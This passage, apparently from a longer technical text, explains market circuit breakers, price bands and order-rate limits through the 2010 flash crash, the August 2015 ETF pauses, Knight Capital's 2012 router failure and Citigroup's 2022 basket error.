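High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they rarely hold large positions for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, while the price fell by about 3 per cent. With few other buyers, the programs then traded mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators' staff compared this to passing a hot potato. The remaining buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, and the price dropped another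 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 a CME rule called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and then climbed.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves. This made sense for each firm, but when the systems paused together, most of the remaining buy and sell orders disappeared. Orders to trade at any price were then matched with quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares changed hands for a cent or for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

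### A selling pace tied to volume

A limit of 9 per cent of volume restrains selling only while volume reflects how much other people want to buy and sell. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), citing the joint report, recounts that the program sent more sell orders as trading volume rose.

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and a program aims to account for 9 per cent of total volume, including its own sales. It will sell about 989 contracts a minute (9 per cent of 10,989). If the other traders start passing contracts back and forth and their volume rises to 50,000 a minute, the program will sell about 4,945 a minute, five times as many, even though nobody wants to own more contracts than before.

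The program's own sales can also create some of the extra volume. If other firms pass on each contract it sells k times, on top of their usual 10,000 trades, its steady rate of sale s satisfies

s = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + k)s], so s = 900 / [1 − 0.09(1 + k)].

The program sells about 1,957 contracts a minute when k is 5 and 9,000 when k is 9. When k exceeds about 10.1, there is no steady rate, and the program sells faster and faster until it has sold everything. Each sale leads to 0.09(1 + k) further sales a minute later, so this quantity is equivalent to the average fan-out b in a chain of decisions.

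On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m., or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, or roughly 6,700 a minute. A fixed limit of 1,000 a minute would have spread the sale over at least 75 minutes, no matter how much other programs traded.

### What caused the crash, and what ended it

The joint report gave the large sale a central role, which the exchange's owner, CME Group, had reason to doubt. CME testified soon after the crash that its markets had functioned properly and that 5.7 million June E-mini contracts had traded that day. The fund company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that total. But the sale took 20 minutes, so comparing it with a whole day's volume is misleading. Some of that volume also came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly, which makes it a poor guide to how many contracts the market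 could absorb.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. The economist Pete Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that they held too few contracts either to cause it or to prevent it. They slowed the fall at first by buying, then made it worse by selling what they had bought. He adds that earlier losses that day had left few buy orders, and that the rush of trading sped up the sale because it targeted 9 per cent of trading volume. The market data firm Nanex put more of the blame on high-frequency traders. In its account, retold on the trading forum NexusFi, the crash began at 2:42:44, when one or more of them reached the most they were willing to hold and sold at once. A forum's summary is weak evidence, but the two accounts do disagree about who started the fall. In both, high-frequency traders sold into a market with few buyers.

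In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, which made selling pressure look stronger than it was. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. His plea did not establish how much he contributed to the crash.

The cause of the recovery is just as uncertain. The price began to recover within seconds of the pause. The pause may have helped, because for five seconds the programs could not pass contracts to one another, while slower buyers had time to send orders. The joint report's staff observed that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew in that interval. But, as with the halts of March 2020, the price might have steadied anyway. The E-mini had just lost nearly 5 per cent in under five minutes, which could have attracted bargain hunters without a pause.

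The fund company's program sold more than half its contracts after the pause, as the market rose, so the pause did not work by removing the largest seller. Individual shares, which had no such pause, fell much further after 2:45. That fits the view that the pause helped, but those shares also traded on many competing exchanges and had lost most of their usual dealers. A single recovery is not enough evidence to determine how much the pause contributed.

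### How the CME pauses a contract

Stop Logic deals with chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a stated level or to buy if it rises to one. One sale can lower the price enough to activate a stop order, and the resulting sale can activate another. Before letting such a chain run, the exchange's computers calculate how far it would move the price, and they pause trading if the price would leave a preset range. For the E-mini in 2010, the range was six index points, or about 0.6 per cent of the day's lowest price. During the pause, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place.

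Stop Logic therefore measures a chain of decisions before it happens and has no time window in the usual sense. It can do this only because the stop orders are already in the exchange's records. Those records don't include a selling program on a fund company's own computer or a firm's private rule to sell once it holds too many contracts.

Velocity Logic is a rate trigger. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, it compares the highest and lowest prices within a very short window to catch moves that go "too far, too fast". The exchange sets the price distance that triggers it in ticks, the smallest steps by which a price can change, and publishes the values by product.

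CME Group's technical page, *Velocity Logic*, describes how the pause works. A fast price move in the lead month, the main delivery date for a contract, triggers it. If that contract belongs to a group such as equities, metals or energy, the whole group stops trading. Otherwise only the contract itself does. Trading in the related options also stops, and the exchange cancels the batches of quotes that dealers had left there. The options resume a few seconds after the futures, so that dealers have a futures price to work from. This is roughly the coordination between related markets that the Brady task force wanted in 1988, on a scale of seconds.

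The exchange doesn't always need to pause trading. Some orders, such as those to trade immediately or not at all, never wait in the queue. If one of these would trigger the rule, the exchange cancels only that unfilled order and leaves the market open.

Restarting depends on the state of the market as well as on a timer. While trading is stopped, traders enter and revise orders, and the exchange calculates the price at which those orders would trade if the market reopened at that moment. When the timer runs out, the exchange checks whether that price lies within a range wider than the normal one. If it does, the market reopens; otherwise, the pause continues for another interval and the exchange checks again, up to a set number of times. Market-wide halts in American shares don't include this check.

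Velocity Logic also pauses trading when prices rise too fast. *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023), by the trading software company CQG, gives an example from a steep rally in Nasdaq 100 futures, where the pause left a gap at 7:31 in the one-minute price chart. A speed limit cannot distinguish a rise caused by a mistaken order from one caused by many people buying on the same good news, so its designers have to keep the pause short enough that an unnecessary one does little harm.

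A second rule covers slower moves. CME Group's *What are Dynamic Circuit Breakers?* describes a 60-minute window and a two-minute halt, or five seconds near the end of trading. After either this rule or Velocity Logic stops a contract, the 60-minute window restarts. That prevents an old price from triggering another halt as soon as trading resumes, but it also allows a contract to move by more than the limit within an hour. Suppose (with invented figures) that the hourly limit is 50 points. A contract falls 40 points in an instant, which triggers Velocity Logic, and then another 45 over the next half hour. It has lost 85 points in well under an hour without triggering the second rule, because only the 45-point fall counts after the window restarts.

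### Limit up, limit down

American regulators began pausing trading in individual shares in June 2010. Under the first rule, a price move of 10 per cent within five minutes paused trading in that share for five minutes. The trigger was a completed trade, so a single trade at an absurd price could cause a pause. The first pause, in shares of the Washington Post Company, followed mistaken trades at about twice the market price.

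The SEC approved the replacement, called limit up, limit down, in 2012. It blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a share only if the price stays at the edge of the band. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff paper (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), describes the rule as it worked in 2015. The middle of the band is the reference price, which starts each day at the opening price. When the average trade price over the last five minutes differs from the reference price by at least 1 per cent, that average becomes the new reference price.

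The band was 5 per cent either side of the reference price for shares in large companies and heavily traded funds priced above $3 (Tier 1), and 10 per cent for other securities above $3 (Tier 2). Both bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes and last 25 minutes of the trading day. Securities priced at $3 or less had wider bands.

Shares cannot trade below the lower edge of the band. If the lowest offer to sell reaches that edge, the share enters a limit state, and buyers have 15 seconds to take up the shares on offer. If offers remain at the edge after that, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes, both on and off the exchanges. The same rule applies when the highest bid reaches the upper edge.

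A hypothetical Tier 1 share has traded steadily at $100 until a large order pushes the price down just after 11:00. The averages below are calculated as if trades arrived at an even pace.

| Time | What happens | Five-minute average | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The share trades at $100 and selling begins | $100.00 | $95.00 to $105.00 |
| 11:00:20 | The lowest offer reaches $95 and the limit state begins | $99.83 | $95.00 to $105.00 |
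| 11:00:35 | Offers remain at $95 and the pause begins | $99.58 | $95.00 to $105.00 |
| 11:05:35 | The share reopens in an auction at $92 | none during the pause | $87.40 to $96.60 |

The average has moved by less than 1 per cent when the pause begins, so the reference price stays at $100. Because no trade can take place below $95, the 15 seconds before the pause do much less harm than the minute's delay in the benefits office, which let hundreds more faulty decisions out. The delay also allows a brief shortage of buyers to end without a pause. At 9:40 a.m. the band would have run from $90 to $110, so the same fall would not have reached its lower edge.

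A share can fall steadily without triggering a pause. If it loses 1 per cent every minute, the five-minute average stays about 2.5 per cent above the current price. The reference price can be up to 1 per cent above that average before it resets, so the share is never more than about 3.5 per cent below the reference price, which is within the usual 5 per cent band. After an hour it has lost 45 per cent of its value without a pause. A sustained fall has to run at about 1.6 per cent a minute to reach the edge of the band. Any trigger based on speed can miss slower falls in this way. For the market as a whole, the fixed limits measured from the previous close partly make up for this.

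Whether the bands improved on the 2010 rule is uncertain. Moise and Flaherty (2017) compared the two for the SEC in *Limit Up-Limit Down Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. They found no drop in clearly erroneous trades, measured by the number of cancelled trades, and Tier 2 securities paused more often than before. Other tests looked for something like the magnet effect. According to a document published by the SEC, the consultancy Cornerstone found that orders thinned out just before a security reached its band, but they thinned out about as much before other large price moves. Either the band made no difference, or traders withdrew because they expected the price to reach it.

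### The pauses of 24 August 2015

The rule's hardest test in those years came on Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices fell worldwide. Trading in individual securities paused 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while four fifths of such products had no pause at all.

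Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or other assets and trade all day themselves. Dealers keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket. When the fund trades below that value, they buy the fund and sell the assets in the basket, and they do the reverse when it trades above. *US Equity Market Structure* (2015), by the fund manager BlackRock, explains that dealers need live prices for nearly everything in the basket to do this safely.

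Those prices were missing that morning. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the opening summary of an SEC staff research note on the events. The E-mini hit a 5 per cent limit before the shares opened, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on turbulent days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Trading volume in exchange-traded products was more than five times its normal level, and the orders waiting near the market price had shrunk by more than 90 per cent. Dealers who could not value the shares a fund owned had good reason to bid low for the fund or stop bidding. The Vanguard Consumer Staples fund briefly fell 32 per cent while the shares it owned were down about 9 per cent.

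The missing prices also kept the market-wide breaker from triggering. Its first limit was a 7 per cent fall in the S&P index, which is calculated mainly from trades on each share's home exchange. For every New York share that had not yet opened, the index still used Friday's closing price, which was three days old. The published index therefore never fell more than 5.2 per cent. SPY, the largest fund tracking it, fell 7.8 per cent, and the staff calculated from live trades that the basket of shares SPY holds was down 8 per cent. The rule's designers would presumably have expected a fall of that size to halt trading.

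Missing prices can't explain everything, because QQQ, a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100, also swung violently even though all the Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time, as InvestmentNews points out. Gerig and Murphy studied 926 ETFs, 231 of which paused, to find what distinguished the ones that did. They ranked the funds on each characteristic and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely as those that lost the fewest. Funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least closely with it, perhaps because investors sell them when they want to leave the whole market quickly. A fund's size made no consistent difference. They did not measure how much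 of each fund's basket had yet to open, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the dealers' explanation.

Of the funds that paused, 78 per cent first did so before 9:45, when the bands were twice their normal width, so widening the bands was not enough to prevent pauses. The pauses also hindered the recovery. BlackRock, which sells ETFs, counted 773 pauses at the upper edge of the band and 505 at the lower, so about 60 per cent of them interrupted a rise.

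Part of the trouble lay in the reset rule. NYSE Arca, the exchange where many of the funds are listed, reopened each one with an auction but limited how far the auction price could move. The SEC's staff concluded that these narrow limits had slowed the funds' rebound, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Suppose a fund's basket is worth $95 but panic selling has driven the fund down to $70, where it pauses. If it can reopen no more than 5 per cent higher, and the new band then allows another 5 per cent, it reaches about $77 before pausing again. The second pause takes it to about $85 and the third to about $94. Only after the fourth can it trade at $95, and by then it has spent at least 20 minutes closed. (The figures are invented, but they show how one bad price can produce several pauses.)

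The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade association, argued that the pauses had worked and blamed reopening rules that differed between exchanges. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought five-minute pauses were too short, because some thinly traded securities paused again almost immediately. But dealers use funds to offset risks elsewhere, and a longer pause in a fund's shares would leave them without a price for longer.

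Later changes dealt mostly with how trading opens and how it reopens after a pause. One amendment made the previous closing price the first reference price for a security whose opening auction produced no trades. Another, which the SEC approved in January 2017, kept a paused security closed on every exchange until its home exchange had reopened it. The exchanges also agreed that if an auction produced no price within its limits, they would wait another five minutes and try again with wider limits, which is close to what the CME already did with its futures.

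### A simulation of price limits and breakers

Limit up, limit down combines a price limit, which lets trading continue within a price band, with a circuit breaker, which stops trading. The effects of the two can rarely be separated in real markets. In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) tested each one separately in a simulated market.

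The simulated market has one stock, with a true value of 10,000, and 1,000 traders who take turns placing an order for a single share. Each trader forms an expectation from the stock's true value, its recent price trend and some random noise. The clock advances by one with each turn. Between times 30,000 and 60,000, a fault turns 15 per cent of orders into immediate sales at the best available price. As the price drops, traders also start selling to limit their losses, and stop once they have had time to work out that the stock's true value has not changed.

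The price limit and the circuit breaker both depend on a length of time, tr, and a distance in price, Pr. The price limit takes the price tr ago and raises any sell order more than Pr below it to exactly Pr below. It likewise lowers any buy order more than Pr above that price to exactly Pr above. The breaker stops all ordering and cancelling for a time once the price has moved by Pr. Mizuta and Yagi tried 35 combinations of the two parameters and ran each 100 times.

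The price fell by an average of 2,054, or about a fifth, when the limits were too loose to have any effect. The ratio Pr/tr, which is the speed of fall that the rule allows, mattered most. The faulty orders drove the price down by about 0.052 per turn. A price limit that allowed falls faster than this barely helped, but a breaker with a short window could still reduce the fall (see the first row below).

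| Window (tr) | Distance (Pr) | Average fall with a price limit | Average fall with a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 302 | 207 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 315 | 315 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 906 | 503 |

With windows of 10,000 turns or more, the price limit and the circuit breaker were almost equally effective in most settings, though the last row is one of the exceptions. With shorter windows, the breaker usually did better because old sell orders built up under the price limit. Traders in the model cancel an unfilled order after 10,000 turns. When the limit's window is shorter than that, sell orders pile up at the lowest permitted price, the limit moves down, and more pile up at the new limit before the first ones expire. In one run with a window of 2,000 turns, this left 1,255 sell orders within 100 points above the market price, and the price could not rise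 past them until they were filled or cancelled.

A test of this explanation cancelled orders beyond the limit instead of moving them. With a window of 2,000 and a distance of 20, the breaker's advantage shrank from 95 points to 3. With the same window and a distance of 100, it shrank only from 427 to 247, so piled-up orders account for part of the gap at looser settings.

The breaker also benefits because the fault ends at turn 60,000 whether or not the market is open, and it does no damage during a pause. If pauses did not count toward the fault's duration, the breaker would lose this advantage. The strictest settings gave the smallest falls, but the simulation included no genuine bad news, so a strict rule could never delay a justified price change.

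Mizuta and Yagi limit their conclusion to erroneous orders and to rules for single shares. They warn that it may not hold when a share's true value changes, or when a breaker is tied to an index and the individual shares have no limits. Their model also leaves out the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches.

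## Knight Capital and limits on how many orders one firm's software may send

Exchanges pause trading only after orders have reached the market and moved a price. A firm can act earlier by limiting the orders its own software sends. It also knows things an exchange doesn't, such as how many shares its customers asked for. Knight Capital, a large American broker, had that information on 1 August 2012, but the software that sent its orders did not use it. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million unwanted trades, which cost it more than $460 million.

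### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main official account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

The fault arose in a router called SMARS. It received customers' orders from Knight's other systems, divided each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme on 1 August for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

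Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a feature it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. On a server with the new code, "yes" marked an order for the exchange's new programme, but on one with the old code it still started Power Peg.

Knight began installing the new code on the eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work.

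Knight had a warning that morning. Some customers had sent orders for trading before the market opened, and from about 8:01 a.m. these orders caused an internal system to e-mail a group of Knight's staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these messages before 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

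When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Knight turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

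Knight's technicians searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible first response to a fault, but this left the old code running on those servers too, and more customer orders started Power Peg. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

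### The counter that Knight had moved

Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the filled shares added up to the size of the parent order. In 2005, two years after retiring the feature, Knight moved the function that counted those shares to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move. The SEC found that this change had disabled the count within Power Peg, and that this was why the eighth server kept sending orders seven years later.

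As a simplified example, suppose a customer wants 500 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. If the counter is inside the loop, each filled order adds 100 to the total, and the loop ends after five. But if the counter is elsewhere, the loop's total stays at zero, and the code still calculates that 500 shares are left to buy even after 5,000 filled orders.

The counter served as a limit on each customer order. It was still in the router, where an engineer looking for a share counter would have found it, but it no longer covered the loop that sent the orders. The same gap can occur in the code of AI agents. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

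Knight's other limits also missed the loop. Several checked orders before they reached the router, and at that point the 212 parent orders were small and valid. A price limit on parent orders also applied to their child orders, but it exempted customers' pre-opening orders for the opening auction, including these 212.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the surplus trades, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router, so passing it had no effect on the orders. This temporary account, the 33 Account, held positions that included trades Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order. By the end, the unwanted positions comprised about $3.5 billion of shares Knight had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million within about a second.

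Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions had come from.

The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check could have caught the problem without anyone knowing about Power Peg, the flags or the missing code. If the 212 customer orders averaged 1,000 shares each (an invented figure), they came to 212,000 shares in total. Stopping each order at twice its proper size would have let through at most 424,000 shares, about a thousandth of what Knight traded.

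### What an American broker must check

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force at the time. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November 2011, eight months before the fault.

The rule in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their access. These brokers must have controls that block certain orders before they enter the market. The controls must stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also stop orders that appear to be mistakes, either because the price or size is outside set bounds or because they look like duplicates.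 The bounds must apply to single orders or to orders over a short period, and a bound on orders over a short period is a rate trigger. The rule lets each broker choose the figures.

The broker that provides the access must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a trading firm that sends orders through it cannot loosen or switch off the limits. A narrow exception covers some of the checks on compliance with other regulations. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker could hand over such checks by contract only to a client that was itself a broker, was better placed to carry them out and was not trading for its own account. Brokers may use independent suppliers' risk tools.

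Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. In the review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the review could not reveal that a control was missing. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that its controls complied.

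Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the gap in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system so that it stopped quoting after its first trade, but did not consider whether its other systems needed a similar change. The SEC (2013) obtained a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule, which was small compared with Knight's loss in the later accident.

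### The European throttle and kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) is more specific than the American rule about the controls a firm must have on its trading algorithms. The firm must automatically block orders that are outside set price bounds or unusually large in value or volume. It must also cap the number of messages it sends to a market, including new orders, changes and cancellations. Under both rules, the firm chooses the figures.

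A firm must include each order in these calculations as soon as it sends it, without waiting for a trade. Otherwise, fast software can exceed a limit before its trades are reported. Suppose a program may buy 1,000 shares, sends 20 orders a second for 100 shares each, and receives a report of each purchase half a second later. A counter that includes orders as they are sent will stop the program at 1,000 shares. If the counter adds up only reported purchases, the program will have sent orders for about 2,000 shares by the time the count reaches 1,000. Knight's position limits had this weakness because they did not count orders that the market had not yet filled.

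The regulation also requires a "repeated automated execution throttle", which counts how many times a firm has applied a trading strategy. After a number of runs that the firm has set in advance, the system must disable itself and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle is designed to stop software that repeats the same action endlessly, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

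The effect of a limit depends on what a firm counts as one run. If each child order counts, a limit of 10,000 would have stopped Knight's router in about seven seconds at the average pace of the fault. But the router normally handled about 1 per cent of American share trading, or some 60 million shares a day at 2012 volumes. In child orders of 100 shares, it would have reached the limit every six or seven minutes on an ordinary day, and someone would have had to restart it each time. Keeping a separate count for each parent order avoids this, because a small investor's order never needs 10,000 child orders. The count would also have to be kept outside the trading code, because an edit to that code could later disconnect it, as happened at Knight.

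The regulation's kill function lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can cancel a faulty program's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must have access to the function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

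A kill function cannot reverse completed trades. It would also have been of limited use against Knight's router if the router had kept running, because new child orders would have replaced the cancelled ones. The regulation therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or system without disrupting the market.

Some of the other requirements would have applied directly to Knight's mistakes. A designated person must review any important change before it goes live, and a firm must set limits on an algorithm's orders and positions before first using the algorithm. Monitoring systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, though someone still has to read it.

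Britain kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU, and that version still included the throttle and the kill function in July 2026. The handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in British markets, lists October 2025 as the last update to its copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*.

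### Citigroup's basket of 2 May 2022

Knight had almost no automatic limits at the point where its orders left the firm, whereas Citigroup's London trading business had many on 2 May 2022, and they stopped most of a very large mistake. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that oversees the financial soundness of large firms, each investigated and published a *Final Notice* (2024).

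A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader then looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. The field's data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount.

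Citigroup's order system had hard limits, which a trader could not override, and soft limits, which produced a warning the trader could dismiss. The hard limits rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. No hard limit applied to the value of the whole basket.

The soft limits were much tighter, with warnings at $100 million for the basket, $50 million for a single order, and 30 per cent of a stock's average daily trading volume. The basket produced 711 warnings in one window, 65 from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The warning about the total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading through the list. A final window correctly showed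 the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The order went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with usual trading volumes. More controls acted on the order there, some after selling had begun.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits in the order system blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
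| Controls suspended them after they had begun to sell | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Most of the suspensions seem to have come from a rate trigger, because the Prudential Regulation Authority counted 234 alerts about orders that had exceeded a message rate. A second control, which suspended sales of a stock if its price had moved 15 per cent since the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and had not reviewed it since.

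People reacted more slowly than the software. The team that usually monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European markets fell, the desk phoned colleagues and searched newswires for the cause. A second team's system hid 226 of the 234 alerts about message rates. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders.

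By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The hard limits helped keep the sales to a small part of the basket, and so did the algorithm's slow schedule, which worked as a throttle and gave the trader time to notice the mistake.

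The two regulators fined Citigroup more than £61 million in total. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, described the case as that regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Hard limits against warnings

Both regulators concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion by the time of the mistake. Citigroup introduced the same limit in London 11 days after the incident. Another hard limit, set at 95 per cent of a stock's average daily volume, would also have blocked the whole basket, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed the algorithms.

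The missing basket limit mattered because a limit on each order does not limit the basket's total. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, well under the $2 billion limit. Citigroup later cut the limit on single orders to $250 million, but a basket of 349 orders could still reach $87 billion. Similarly, limits on the depth and fan-out of each chain of decisions do not limit the total number of decisions unless the number of chains is also limited.

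One argument for warnings is that a large order is often genuine, and a trader who knows the client's wishes is better placed to judge it than someone setting a fixed limit in advance. Warnings also allow much tighter limits, since a false alarm delays an order by only a few seconds. Citigroup's soft limit for a basket was $100 million, less than twice the intended sale of $58 million, while New York's hard limit was nearly 70 times the intended sale. A mistake that turned $58 million into $3 billion would have passed the hard limit, and only a warning could have caught it.

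But a warning works only if the person reads it and is willing to doubt themselves. Citigroup asked the trader who had just made the mistake to check for it, and let them dismiss hundreds of warnings with one button. A single window showing the basket's value in large figures, or a requirement to retype the amount, would have been harder to overlook. Still, a trader who is sure of having entered $58 million might click past a correct figure, as this one did with the $196 billion.

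The European Commission's regulation takes a middle course by letting a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. The firm's risk managers must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. Genuine large orders can still go through, but only after someone who did not enter them has reviewed them. The review takes time, which might be expensive in a fast market.

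### Bursts, loose limits and other firms

Limits on how many orders a firm's software may send stop some legitimate trading. Orders surge when the market opens and after important news. If a broker's router shuts down at such a moment, its customers' orders go unfilled and its own hedges are left half-finished.

A limit can be set well above a busy day's trading rate and still catch a fault as extreme as Knight's. If Knight's router normally handled 60 million shares over a trading day, its usual pace was about 150,000 a minute. The fault traded 8.8 million a minute, more than 50 times as many. A limit at ten times the usual pace would have allowed for a hectic opening and still triggered almost at once. It would not catch a fault that tripled the volume, and such a fault might cost a firm a great deal before anyone noticed.

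Even a correct rejection can do harm if staff then resubmit only one of two orders that belong together. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to transfer about 3.5 million shares of a European company, and Citigroup planned to buy and sell that number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the monitoring system did not link the two orders.

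Frequent false trips put pressure on a firm to loosen its limits, and it is easy to forget to tighten them again. Citigroup's price control stayed at its pandemic setting for more than two years. Both regulators found that the original 5 per cent setting would have reduced the sales on 2 May. In a related part of the business, traders changed a limit on order values 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval required by the firm's policy. A limit is closer to a warning than to a hard limit if the people it restrains can change it at will. An expiry date on each temporary increase would restore the old limit automatically.

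These cases don't show how well such limits work on average. Regulators publish detailed accounts of failures that reached the market, while an order that a firm's own software rejects usually leaves no public record. Both firms were also legally required to have effective controls at the time of their failures, so the rules did not guarantee that a firm would build the right limit in the right place.

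A firm's limits also cover only its own orders. If 40 firms each allow their software to sell up to $100 million a minute, together they can sell $4 billion a minute without exceeding any firm's limit. On 6 May 2010, the fund company's program and the high-frequency traders' programs made one another's effects worse, and a check inside one firm would not have shown the combined effect.

The EU's companion standard for trading venues, which the FCA's handbook reproduces as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, provides for throttles on the number of orders per second. But an exchange sees only the orders sent to it. Citigroup's basket went to exchanges in 13 countries, and none of them could have known that the orders it received were part of a $444 billion mistake.

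An exchange can still notice abnormal orders when a firm's own control fails. In May 2021, a year before the mistaken basket, another Citigroup router sent an exchange 600 orders a second, for a total of more than a million in half an hour. A software defect had switched off one of the router's limits and gone unnoticed for four months. The exchange noticed the abnormal activity and alerted Citigroup, which cancelled the orders by hand.

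## Software services that call one another: breakers and retry limits

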